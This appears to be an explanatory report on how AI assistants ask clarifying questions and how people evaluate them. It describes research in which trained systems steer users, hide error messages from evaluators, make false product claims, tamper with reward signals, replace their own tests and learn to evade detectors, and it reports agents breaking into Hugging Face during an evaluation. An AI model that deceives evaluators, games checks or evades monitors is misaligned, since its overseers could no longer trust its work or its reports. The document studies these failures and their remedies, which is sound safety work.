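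Agents that act on a guess can do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) examines five widely used set-ups for managing software systems and reports that agents changed the wrong system mainly because the instructions were unclear about which one to change. Signs that a mistake could do widespread damage had little effect on the agents' behaviour. By the rule for valuing questions, these signs should have had a large effect, since asking is worth more when a mistake would do more harm.

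*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that applies that rule at each step. It lists several things the user might want, simulates the user's answers to a few possible questions, and asks one only if that is better than acting immediately. In one test, it planned household tasks, such as making an omelette, for simulated users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model specially trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

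REVOIR also takes into account that users can correct mistakes. When corrections take little effort, it often acts first, because a correction can be as informative as an answer. Ordinary reasoning models did not make this calculation, and they generally asked for less clarification when they had more time to reason.

A model can also learn which questions to ask without calculating how valuable each one is. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed up to 15 details from descriptions of photographs. A small language model received what was left, questioned a simulated user who had the full description, and then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of the missing details it recovered.

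When the model could ask one question per missing detail, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. The trained model did no better than the original when neither could ask questions, so the improvement came from asking better questions, not from guessing more accurately.

The researchers then tested the model with 76 people over 456 rounds. In each round, a person described a photograph and answered questions for as long as they liked, and an image generator tried to recreate it. The trained model produced closer matches, even though people answered an average of 2.81 questions per round instead of 4.90. Its questions were longer, but the rounds were about a minute and a half shorter. Participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they never had to work out what they wanted.

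*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes a way to reward each clarifying question separately. A fixed reference model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward depends on how much the reply raises that probability.

Asking the right questions doesn't guarantee a good result. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 100 software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, and had AI agents question a simulated client before building. They then tested each agent's understanding in a separate session, so that the test questions could not give hints to the agent doing the work. The best performer, GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5% on understanding, but only 67% of its programs passed all their tests.

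Sometimes the person doesn't know the answer either. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, found that 56% of the initial instructions in 100 real coding sessions left out something the project needed. In their main example, an online checkout keeps timing out, so the owner asks an agent to add a feature that retries the payment. The payment records show that most of these customers have already paid, so a retry would charge them twice.

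In tests on tasks of this kind, the success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower when they received only the owner's partial understanding instead of the full requirements. The models could ask questions, but the simulated owner didn't know what was missing. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence helped, though a large gap remained. An agent that reads the records can ask a much better question, such as whether the owner still wants to retry these payments given that most of them went through. That question will probably, and rightly, change the owner's mind.

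### The incentive to obtain easier instructions

A system can also change people's minds in ways that don't help them. Suppose the shop's chatbot gets every customer to choose the first reading by asking, "You'd like a really stunning picture, as most serious buyers do, wouldn't you?" Every customer says yes and gets the television with the best picture, but only half of them originally wanted that. The recommendations are worth 0 on average, as they were without a question, and asking subtracts 0.1, so asking is now worth −0.1 instead of 0.7.

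Each record still shows that the chatbot asked, the customer agreed and the shop delivered, so someone who read the conversations one at a time could find consent in all of them. A comparison with a neutral survey might raise suspicion, since only 47.5% of customers would normally have chosen the best picture.

A chatbot that aimed to give customers what they originally wanted would have no reason to do this. But in *User manipulation*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explains that a system that follows instructions will expect to succeed more often when the instructions are easier. Unless its designers prevent it, the system therefore has an incentive to influence the person who gives them.

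In the shop, for example, suppose the chatbot always finds the television with the best picture, because the table of features lists every set's resolution. It finds the best value 80% of the time and the easiest set to use 60% of the time. The shop gives it 1 point for delivering what the customer asked for in their answer and −1 for failing, and deducts 0.1 for asking. As before, customers benefit only if they get what they originally wanted.

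| How the chatbot asks | Average score | Average value to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrally | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| By steering everyone to the best picture | 0.90 | −0.10 |

Steering raises the score by half and leaves customers worse off than if the chatbot had guessed the first reading without asking. The chatbot can learn to steer without planning to, because if some wordings produce more requests for the best picture, training on the score will make those wordings more common. The process that taught Liang and colleagues' chatbot to make false claims could also shape a chatbot's questions.

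### Asking without steering

One remedy is to record what people want before the system talks to them, and to score the system against that record. Pranav M R and colleagues trained their model this way. The full description existed before the conversation, so the model could gain nothing by persuading the simulated user to want a different picture. A shop could have a person or a fixed form ask customers about their needs first. But scoring against the earlier record would penalise the agent that warned the owner about charging customers twice, because its warning changed the original request.

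Another remedy is to choose questions for how much their answers reveal, without rewarding any particular answer, as Mindermann and colleagues' method does. If everyone gives the same answer to a steering question, the answer reveals nothing, so the method would choose a different question. Dong and colleagues' rule would also reject the steering question, because its net value is −0.1. Both safeguards work only if the system accounts for how its wording affects the answers. If it takes the answers at face value, the steering question looks as good as a neutral one. Rewarding the system afterwards for how easily it completes the task would also restore the incentive to steer.

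Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry on an AI safety website, considers much more capable systems that carry out limited tasks and can consult their users before and during each one. It notes that this works only if the system detects that a situation is ambiguous. It also lists as unsolved the problem of explaining things to people without searching for whatever makes them respond as if they had understood. Such a search could settle on a satisfying but false explanation.

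In a discussion below the entry, Paul Christiano suggests a system that usually predicts what instruction a person would give and acts on the prediction, contacting them only occasionally. His main reason is that people can't take part in every decision. Such a system would also have fewer conversations where it could steer people. Christiano expects most prediction errors to be harmless, because even a crude model of a person can predict that they wouldn't give instructions that lead to their own death.

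Yudkowsky worries that if part of the system searches for plans the person would approve, it may find one they would approve by mistake, even if every prediction is correct. This is the same problem as Armstrong's siren world, except that the inspector is predicted rather than real. Christiano accepts that something could go wrong if the system optimised its plans to avoid objections, but thinks it should never do so. The two disagree about whether designers can build a useful system that predicts people's instructions without also searching for ways to get their approval.

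All these proposals would be easier to carry out with a precise definition of steering. One candidate is any change in what a person wants compared with what they would have wanted if the system had said nothing. The warning about double charges counts as steering under that definition, unless the definition separates people's plans from their deeper aims. The owner gave up the plan to retry payments but still wanted customers to pay exactly once. This distinction works well for the checkout but is less helpful to someone deciding what kind of career or society they want, because the aims themselves are in question.

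The standard could instead be what the person would conclude after long reflection, as in indirect normativity. Good advice would move them toward that conclusion, and manipulation would move them away from it. But nobody can observe the conclusion, and it may depend on what the person happens to think about first. A ban on false statements is easier to enforce, but a system can still steer people by choosing which true facts to mention.

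Designers could also try to build a system that provides information and is indifferent to what the person decides. This suits a choice between televisions. It is harder to apply when the system has to explain something difficult, because a good teacher notices misunderstandings and keeps trying until they are gone. That means trying to change what the student believes, which often changes what the student wants.

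Asking people beforehand which kinds of influence they would accept is safer than only asking afterwards whether they felt manipulated, since successful manipulation may leave them satisfied. For example, customers might say they welcome price comparisons but object to flattery, and the chatbot can't yet have influenced that answer.

The difficulty is greatest when people work out what they want while answering. A customer who has never thought about ease of use may start to care about it because the chatbot mentions it, or may settle on picture quality because that option came first. The shop can test for this by showing similar groups of customers the same options in different orders. If the groups give clearly different answers, many customers probably had no settled preference until the order helped create one.

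## Choosing what the evaluator sees, and when

Someone who knows exactly what they want can still approve the wrong output if they see only part of what happened. Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which came closer to the goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes one robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

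From that camera angle, a fake grasp looked as good as a real one and won the same approval, so the robot didn't need to understand cameras or people to learn the trick. Once the researchers noticed it, they solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators judge depth. Collecting more choices from the same angle would only have strengthened the robot's habit of faking grasps.

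### Two effects of a partial view

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what happens when evaluators see only part of what a system does. Their theory assumes a careful, fair evaluator who considers everything that could have produced what they see and rates the system by the average value of those possibilities, weighted by how likely each one seems. If developers train the system as though the evaluator had seen everything, it learns to maximise how good its work looks.

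Averaged over many runs, the appearance of a system's work is related to its true value as follows:

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

Lang and colleagues compare the trained system with the one that would truly serve the evaluator best, and define two ways in which the trained system can fall short:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained system looks better than the best one, and the evaluator overestimates it more.
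- **Overjustification:** the evaluator underestimates the trained system less than the best one, but its work is worth less.

Suppose the trained system looks better to the evaluator than the truly best system but has a lower true value. By the formula, at least one of the two effects must then be present: the trained system has a larger overestimate or a smaller underestimate than the best one. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

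In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who helped develop the theory, compares the system to a child told by his parents to clean the house. Deceptive inflation is like sweeping dirt under the couch. Overjustification is like carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so his parents will see it, which takes longer and interrupts their television. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

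### Hidden errors and unwanted proof

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, software for running calculations on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only a log of messages, and the assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and installing CUDA successfully earns another 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, or 6 if the assistant hides the failure. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time.

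If the assistant leaves the error messages in, a success is worth 11 and a failure −4, for an average of 3.5. Hiding errors lowers the value of a failure to −5 and the average to 3.0. But a hidden failure leaves the same log as a run in which the assistant installed the drivers and stopped, which is worth 1. An evaluator who thinks the two are equally likely rates this log at −2, halfway between 1 and −5. Hiding errors therefore appears to be worth 4.5 on average, more than the 3.5 for leaving them in, so training favours it.

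A more suspicious evaluator would help only if they were more than 83% sure that a missing message meant a hidden failure, but too much suspicion causes a different problem. If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the assistant should install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1. An evaluator who is 90% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure rates this at −4.4. Training then favours attempting the CUDA installation with all the error messages showing, which is worth −2.5 on average, because the evaluator doesn't underrate it.

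In another example, the assistant installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. Installing Python earns 1 point, installing NumPy earns another 5, and a failed attempt loses 1. The usual installation command reports only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as no attempt. The assistant can also ask for a long record of the installation, which proves that it worked but loses 1 point because the evaluator doesn't want to read it. The table again assumes that half of attempts succeed. The last two columns show how each choice looks to evaluators who think a log with no errors means a successful installation 10% or 90% of the time.

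| What the assistant does | True value | Apparent value at 10% trust | Apparent value at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy quietly | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Installs NumPy with a long record | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Skips NumPy | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

The distrustful evaluator gets an unwanted record (overjustification), while the trusting one doesn't realise that NumPy is missing (deceptive inflation). The quiet installation never looks best at any level of trust, because skipping NumPy always produces the same silent log without risking a visible failure. When the researchers trained simple systems on these examples, behaviour changed almost exactly where the theory predicted.

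Filan suggests that overjustification can be useful, because people who worry about what their system is doing, or who are designing its successor, may want the extra information even if it makes the work less efficient. Designers should therefore decide how much efficiency they would give up for that information before they treat the long record as waste.

Lang and colleagues also tried to correct the training for the evaluator's beliefs, assuming they knew those beliefs exactly. The assistant then chose the quiet installation of NumPy at both levels of trust. It still hid CUDA errors, because a successful installation produces the same log with or without the instruction to hide errors. Ratings based on that log can't show whether the evaluator prefers the instruction to be included, however many there are. Real evaluators' beliefs are also hard to know and vary from person to person.

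*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests the simpler precaution of training the reward model only on what the evaluator saw. If the reward model reads the assistant's commands but the raters saw only the messages, the instruction that hides errors will appear alongside good ratings, and the model may learn to reward that instruction.

The evaluator could also get better evidence. Trying to use NumPy would quickly show whether it is installed, so the assistant would no longer need a long record to prove it. The same test wouldn't settle the CUDA case, because CUDA is missing whether the assistant stopped early or hid a failure. To distinguish the two, the evaluator needs a list of the commands the assistant ran. Whoever sets up the check therefore has to work out which good and bad runs look alike, and then find evidence that tells them apart.

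### Rating before or after the outcome

Some of the evidence doesn't exist yet when the evaluator gives a rating. A customer who rates the shop's chatbot at the end of a conversation has to predict how happy they will be with the television, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. Liang and colleagues argue that this is why their chatbot learned to make false claims.

Suppose the shop's table doesn't list the resolution of one television, and 30% of such televisions have 8K. Ignoring price, buying a suitable television scores 1, buying an unsuitable one scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know the resolution, the customer leaves. If it claims 8K, the customer buys the television and expects a score of 1, but the true average is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4.

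Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), has the evaluator rate the service only after seeing a simulated outcome. The customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, and a language model then simulates what happens next. The table shows the reward each answer would get if ratings matched the expected or simulated score.

| The chatbot's answer | Rated at once | Rated after a simulation that ignores the chatbot's claim | Rated after a simulation that believes the claim |
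|---|---|---|---|
| "The resolution isn't listed" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Yes, it has 8K" | 1 | −0.4 | 1 |

An immediate rating rewards the false claim because the claim raises the customer's hopes. The conversation can affect which television the customer buys, but rating the simulated outcome removes that reward only if the conversation doesn't affect whether that television has 8K. One way to ensure this is to leave the conversation out of the simulator's instructions.

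Liang and colleagues point out that the simulator can then be inaccurate without giving the chatbot a reason to distort the simulator's predictions, but the chatbot can still benefit from its mistakes. If the simulator predicted that 60% of televisions with no listed resolution had 8K, a false claim would score 0.2 on average, more than the honest answer. The chatbot can't change the simulator's predictions, but it can learn to talk customers into whatever the simulator overrates.

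The simulation also has to run far enough into the future for the relevant effects to appear. A television's resolution becomes clear almost immediately, but the effects of career advice may take years. Liang and colleagues prove that the largest possible error from ending the simulation early shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer. If each period counts 10% less than the one before, simulating 22 more periods cuts that error to about a tenth.

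### What the shopping experiments found

The researchers measured simulated customers' ratings and true utility on scales from −1 to 1. In one version, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback had an average rating of 0.97 and a true utility of −0.71. Training with simulated outcomes lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the chatbot's own small model replaced a much larger one as the simulator, so most of the benefit in this test didn't depend on a powerful simulator.

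In the study with real people, ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell once buyers learned the outcome. The study also tested a chatbot trained with simulated outcomes. Each of the 200 participants used one of the two chatbots, choosing which questions to ask and reading prepared answers. Participants who didn't buy anything got no new information before their second rating. Buyers also said whether they would keep the product or return it.

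| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A shop comparing the two chatbots by their immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference, with the worse one slightly ahead. For the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes, the immediate rating was correlated with true utility.

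The training used no human ratings. To check the simulated feedback, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios from the training data. In all ten, the majority preferred the chatbot that the language model had chosen. This is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 74%.

The chatbots were also small, based on Llama models with seven or eight billion parameters, and their tasks were narrow. Training with simulated outcomes worked for recommending restaurants and courses too, but these tasks had the same form, with three options and a table that settled which ones were suitable. Training with simulated outcomes in the shop also helped somewhat on a set of tests for made-up information, where a chatbot scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 before this training and 0.43 after training on immediate feedback. *Machine Bullshit*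 (2025), a later study, found that models trained on immediate feedback in the shop had become more indifferent to the truth.

Seeing the outcome doesn't help evaluators catch omissions that the outcome doesn't reveal. In one test, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The shop had one for $950 and another for $770, but a chatbot trained with simulated outcomes presented the $950 model as the only suitable one. By the shop's formula, buying it is worth 770/950, or 0.81. The customer gets adjustable racks and never learns about the cheaper model, so they have no reason to complain. Evaluators would need to see the complete table to notice the omission.

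### Choosing the evidence

For most checks, the practical choice is among four kinds of evidence.

| What the evaluator gets | What it can expose | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A log of the commands and other tools the system used | Skipped steps, hidden errors and work missing from the final report | Time to read it and enough expertise to see what matters |
| The finished program, to run | Failures on the cases tested | A safe place to run it and well-chosen test cases |
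| The source documents | Invented or misread facts | Finding the relevant passages and repeating part of the work |
| The outcome, after a delay | Promises that don't come true | Fewer and later ratings, and harm to anyone affected by a bad outcome |

An AI agent's final report on its own work is a poor substitute for a log of its actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the two in 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a language model that read only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the log. Many of the missing actions were probably trivial, but reports were no more complete in sessions that later needed human correction. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done.

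The log should come from the software that carried out the actions, because an agent's description of its actions can be wrong too. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an early study in which the most common error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one visible in the screenshot. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent to order pizza. One participant read that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

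A full log often contains the evidence an evaluator needs. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure in 72% of failed runs, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. But evaluators have to know what to look for. In 44 of the runs, a verifying agent approved work that it should have rejected. Depending on the run, it would have needed to check where a claimed fact came from, the system's actual state, or whether the agents were working on the task the user asked for.

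People reading logs also miss things. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried several ways of presenting an agent's work to groups of 12 people. People found the fewest errors when they saw a flowchart of the overall process. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A later design, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster but didn't make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate. When people using this design missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the ordinary display.

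Another AI can read the log for the evaluator, but that AI needs checking too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an AI to compare reports with logs. In a sample of difficult cases, it accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human reader found unsupported. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one model search the full record for deception and another verify what the first found. Training agents with penalties for the verified cases reduced deception more than the other methods they tried.

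An evaluator can avoid some of this reading by running the program, since a persuasive explanation can't make broken code work. But the results apply only to the cases someone thought to test, and they don't show how the agent got the program working. An evaluator who cares whether the agent deleted files or switched off a safety check along the way still needs the log.

Evaluators most need the source documents when an output could be neat and plausible but wrong. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), an agent processing a CV treated a fictional place as a real location in Europe, which a reader could easily miss in the finished result. Another agent read the existing reviews before updating a spreadsheet but didn't use them to filter out the old ones. An evaluator who skimmed its log might be reassured to see the reading step, but comparing the spreadsheet with the reviews would reveal the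 mistake.

A link to a source may not be enough to verify an answer. *HANSEL* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts search results by price and filters them by location. Someone who follows the agent's link may see the page without those settings and then have to recreate the search. Saving the page as the agent saw it would reduce this work but require much more storage.

Waiting for the outcome can expose failures that nobody thought to look for. An assistant that reports a failed booking as a success may earn a good rating that evening, but not after the customer arrives at the hotel. By then the trip is ruined, and long delays also make it harder to work out which piece of advice caused a bad result. Simulation is therefore more suitable than waiting for serious or irreversible decisions. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) proposes showing people the simulated consequences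 of an agent's planned actions before they approve any of them. The paper doesn't test the idea, and the simulation would have to exclude the agent's own arguments for its plan.

Evaluators who can't wait for every outcome can still learn from some of them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for a particular answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the chatbot 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. When they didn't see the correct answers, the chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time if it was always right and 48% of the time if it was always wrong. Experience with a system therefore taught people how far to trust it only if they found out when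 it had been wrong. Before its evaluators rate a new batch of conversations, a shop could tell them which customers from the last batch returned their televisions.

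## Keeping one human judgement out of the optimisation

The shop's panel of reviewers can compare finished conversations with the table of features, and it could also learn which customers returned their televisions. The panel's approval is much better evidence that the chatbot is honest if the developers hold its verdicts out of training and use them only to decide whether to launch. They will be tempted to train on the verdicts, because nobody else can judge the chatbot so well.

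### Four ways to use a verdict

Suppose the developers train ten candidate chatbots in different ways. Three are honest, and the panel approves all three. The other seven make false claims. The panel rejects six of them, but the seventh is so convincing that it gets the highest rating of the ten.

Four of the ten candidates pass, and three of those are honest, so if the developers pick a candidate at random and it passes, it has a 75% chance of being honest.

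Now suppose the developers train all ten chatbots on the panel's verdicts, with a penalty for failing. The six rejected chatbots can learn to pass by becoming honest or by becoming as convincing as the seventh. If they all become convincing, all ten will pass, but only 30% of them will be honest. The panel's approval then no longer helps the developers identify the honest ones, even though the panel is as careful as before.

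Training on the verdicts would be better if it made at least five of the six honest, since at least eight of the ten would then be honest. But the panel couldn't tell the developers whether this had happened, because all ten would pass either way.

Other uses fall between these two. In the table, each use gives the search more information about the panel than the one above it. The last column shows the maximum information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question.

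| How the shop uses the panel | Launches an honest chatbot | Launches a dishonest one | Launches nothing | Information passed to the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single veto: the panel judges one random candidate | 30% | 10% | 60% | 1 bit |
| Veto and retry: the panel judges candidates in random order until one passes | 75% | 25% | 0% | 3.5 bits |
| Ranking: the panel rates all ten and the shop launches the winner | 0% | 100% | 0% | 22 bits |
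| Training signal: the developers train on 10,000 of the panel's comparisons | 30% or less, if the other seven are all convincing | 70% or more | 0% | 10,000 bits |

Retrying has eleven possible results, since any of the ten candidates could be the first to pass, or all ten could fail. That is about 3.5 bits of information. Ranking ten candidates has 3.6 million possible results, or about 22 bits. The extra information can help the search find what people want, but it also lets the search fit the panel more closely, including the panel's mistakes.

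In both of the first two rows, a chatbot that passes has a 75% chance of being honest. Retrying launches a dishonest chatbot more often only because it always launches something. That becomes a serious problem if all the candidates share a flaw. For example, if none of the ten were honest, retrying would always launch the convincing one, while a single veto would launch it only 10% of the time.

The 75% figure also depends on developers not using the reason one candidate failed to design the next. If the panel explains its objection and the developers change only what it objected to, they are fitting the chatbot to the panel's opinion, and after enough rounds the veto acts as a slow training signal.

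A ranking does worse than a veto here because it selects whichever candidate the panel likes most. But a ranking can only select tricks that a candidate already uses, while training can produce new tricks and improve them.

### Training against a checker

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) compared these uses of a checker directly. Its agents collected apples in REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores the agent's feedback in physical objects. The distance between two blocks represents the latest reward, so an agent can raise its reward by pushing a block, which the paper calls tampering.

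They trained a detector on recorded examples of tampering and of normal behaviour. It caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. They then trained a new agent with a penalty based on the detector's estimate of the probability of tampering, and ended the episode whenever that estimate exceeded 50%. The new agent eventually learned to move the blocks in a way that the detector missed, and tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes.

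Uesato and colleagues suggest using such a detector to decide whether to deploy a system. They also warn that if developers trained the agent against the detector, detected tampering would fall just as it would if the agent had stopped tampering.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied the problem in language models. They trained a small model on three tasks, each with a loophole in its scoring. The model could raise its score by replacing the tests for its own code, agreeing with patients who suggested a wrong diagnosis, or adding invented facts to a biography. The checkers were either AI judges that read the answers or small classifiers that read the model's internal activity.

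In the coding task, most runs still ended in cheating when the researchers simply penalised every answer that a checker flagged. The checkers' accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well they worked during it. The researchers also simulated checkers that made mistakes at random, and those with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real checkers that had started out equally or more accurate.

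The model can't learn to exploit random mistakes. With a simulated checker that was right 90% of the time, cheating scored an average of about 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25. But real checkers make mistakes in patterns, which the model can learn to exploit.

Stronger use of the verdicts suppressed more cheating, but the model also learned more evasion. With light penalties, the model cheated and was occasionally penalised. In the medical task, design improvements such as a more capable judge and a lower threshold for flagging answers reduced wrongful agreement to the level of a model trained without the loophole.

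Wong and colleagues trained a model against one AI judge, and that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which played no part in training, also fell by 30% to 34%. Keeping a judge out of training therefore isn't enough if it shares weaknesses with one used in training. The study tested only AI judges, so its figures don't show how quickly a model would learn to evade human ones.

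### Separating the action from the approval

Developers often need human approval during training because they have no other way to express what they want. They can still reduce the agent's reward for influencing that approval. Uesato and colleagues' method, decoupled approval, separates the action an agent takes from the action it asks a human to judge.

At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same probability distribution. It carries out the first and asks the evaluator about the second. Training then adjusts the probability of the second action according to the evaluator's rating. If the first action distorts that rating, the distortion benefits an action chosen separately, so on average training doesn't reinforce the tampering.

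For example, a chatbot might either answer honestly, which the evaluator rates at 1, or alter the rating form so that every rating rises by 10, which the evaluator would rate at 0. It currently does each half the time.

| Average rating received | Honest answer | Altering the form |
|---|---|---|
| When the evaluator rates the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| When the evaluator rates a separately drawn action | 6 | 5 |

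In the second row, there is a 50% chance that the chatbot has just altered the form, whichever action it asks about. Both ratings therefore rise by 5 on average, and the honest answer's rating is still higher by 1.

The proof for the version used with policy gradients, a common training method, follows the same reasoning. The change to the agent after it asks about action k is proportional to

(δ(k) + c) × ∇ log π(k)

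where δ(k) is the evaluator's true approval, c is the distortion, π(k) is the probability of action k, and ∇ is the direction of change that makes k more likely. Since c doesn't depend on k, its average effect is the average of c times the average of ∇ log π(k). The latter is zero because the probabilities must always add up to 1. The distortion therefore cancels out on average.

In the main REALab task, the agent could collect small apples worth 1 point each and then open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. A program trained on the true rewards stood in for the human evaluator.

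| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with the tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval instead of ordinary rewards. The approval already accounted for long-term consequences, so the researchers could train the agent to maximise only the rating of its next action. This removed the incentive to seek out the blocks, though the agent still moved them when they were on its way. Decoupling reduced that behaviour to the level of an agent with secure rewards. With a second learning algorithm, decoupling cut tampering from 26% to 12%.

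The proof assumes that tampering raises all ratings by the same amount. Putting an evaluator in a good mood might have roughly that effect. But a chatbot could convince evaluators that confident answers are the most helpful, which would raise the ratings of confident answers in particular. Decoupled approval could then reinforce the persuasion. The method also doesn't correct honest mistakes. An evaluator who believes a false claim about 8K will approve it whether or not the chatbot has just made that claim.

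Evaluators also have a harder job because they must predict the effects of an action the agent may never take. The experiments used around 100 million steps, far more than a panel could rate. Uesato and colleagues note that other approval-based methods have learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so some cases could need much less feedback.

### Approving each step in advance

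Some tricks take several steps. For example, an agent that writes the tests for its own program could make them easy and then write a program that does little more than pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach this because it credits the earlier step for later rewards.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes this credit. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, the two methods maximise different quantities:

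ordinary reinforcement learning: reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

MONA: reward for this step + evaluator's approval of this step

The evaluator bases approval on how useful they expect the step to be. An agent can therefore learn a long plan, but only if the evaluator can see why each step is worth taking. The evaluator doesn't have to recognise tricks. For example, an agent that writes easy tests gets no credit for the benefit they bring later, and it earns no extra approval unless easy tests look like a good idea to the evaluator.

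The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback in each. In the first, a language model wrote test cases and then a program. Another model judged whether the test cases were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The researchers had initially told the first model to program badly, to leave room for improvement. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower in training but wrote programs that did better on separate, more thorough tests.

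In the second setting, a model removed the applicant's nationality from a loan application and then decided on the loan using only its rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more or less favourably depending on nationality, and the monitor rarely penalised this. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

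The third setting was a grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box in the hole. Agents trained to plan many steps ahead blocked the camera with one box, then earned reward for pushing in both. The agent trained with MONA pushed in only one box, as the researchers intended.

This protection depends on the evaluator giving approval without seeing the outcome. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the forecast with the measured result of letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision. The model again learned to hide nationality in its descriptions, because the copy responded to those descriptions.

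Liang and colleagues advise rating a chatbot's answers after simulating the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this can discourage flattery and similar one-step tricks, but argue that it can reward tricks that take several steps. The shop could get some of the benefits of both approaches by training on approval given in advance and reserving outcome-based ratings for the held-out check.

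MONA does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step. A chatbot can still earn a higher rating by telling an evaluator what they want to hear, and a programming model can write code that detects the test cases and returns the expected answers. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the evaluator to judge accurately.

The method also prevents an agent from learning good plans that the evaluator doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An evaluator would probably not have approved it in advance.

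In January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA for the AI systems of the time, because those systems' mistakes did limited damage and were usually easy to detect. Both reasons are weaker now. Wong and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after some of its own testers had sensed a problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including attempts to make better use of recent data and of what ChatGPT remembered about each user. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

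Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good advice). Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks", which are meant to catch problems that the other tests miss.

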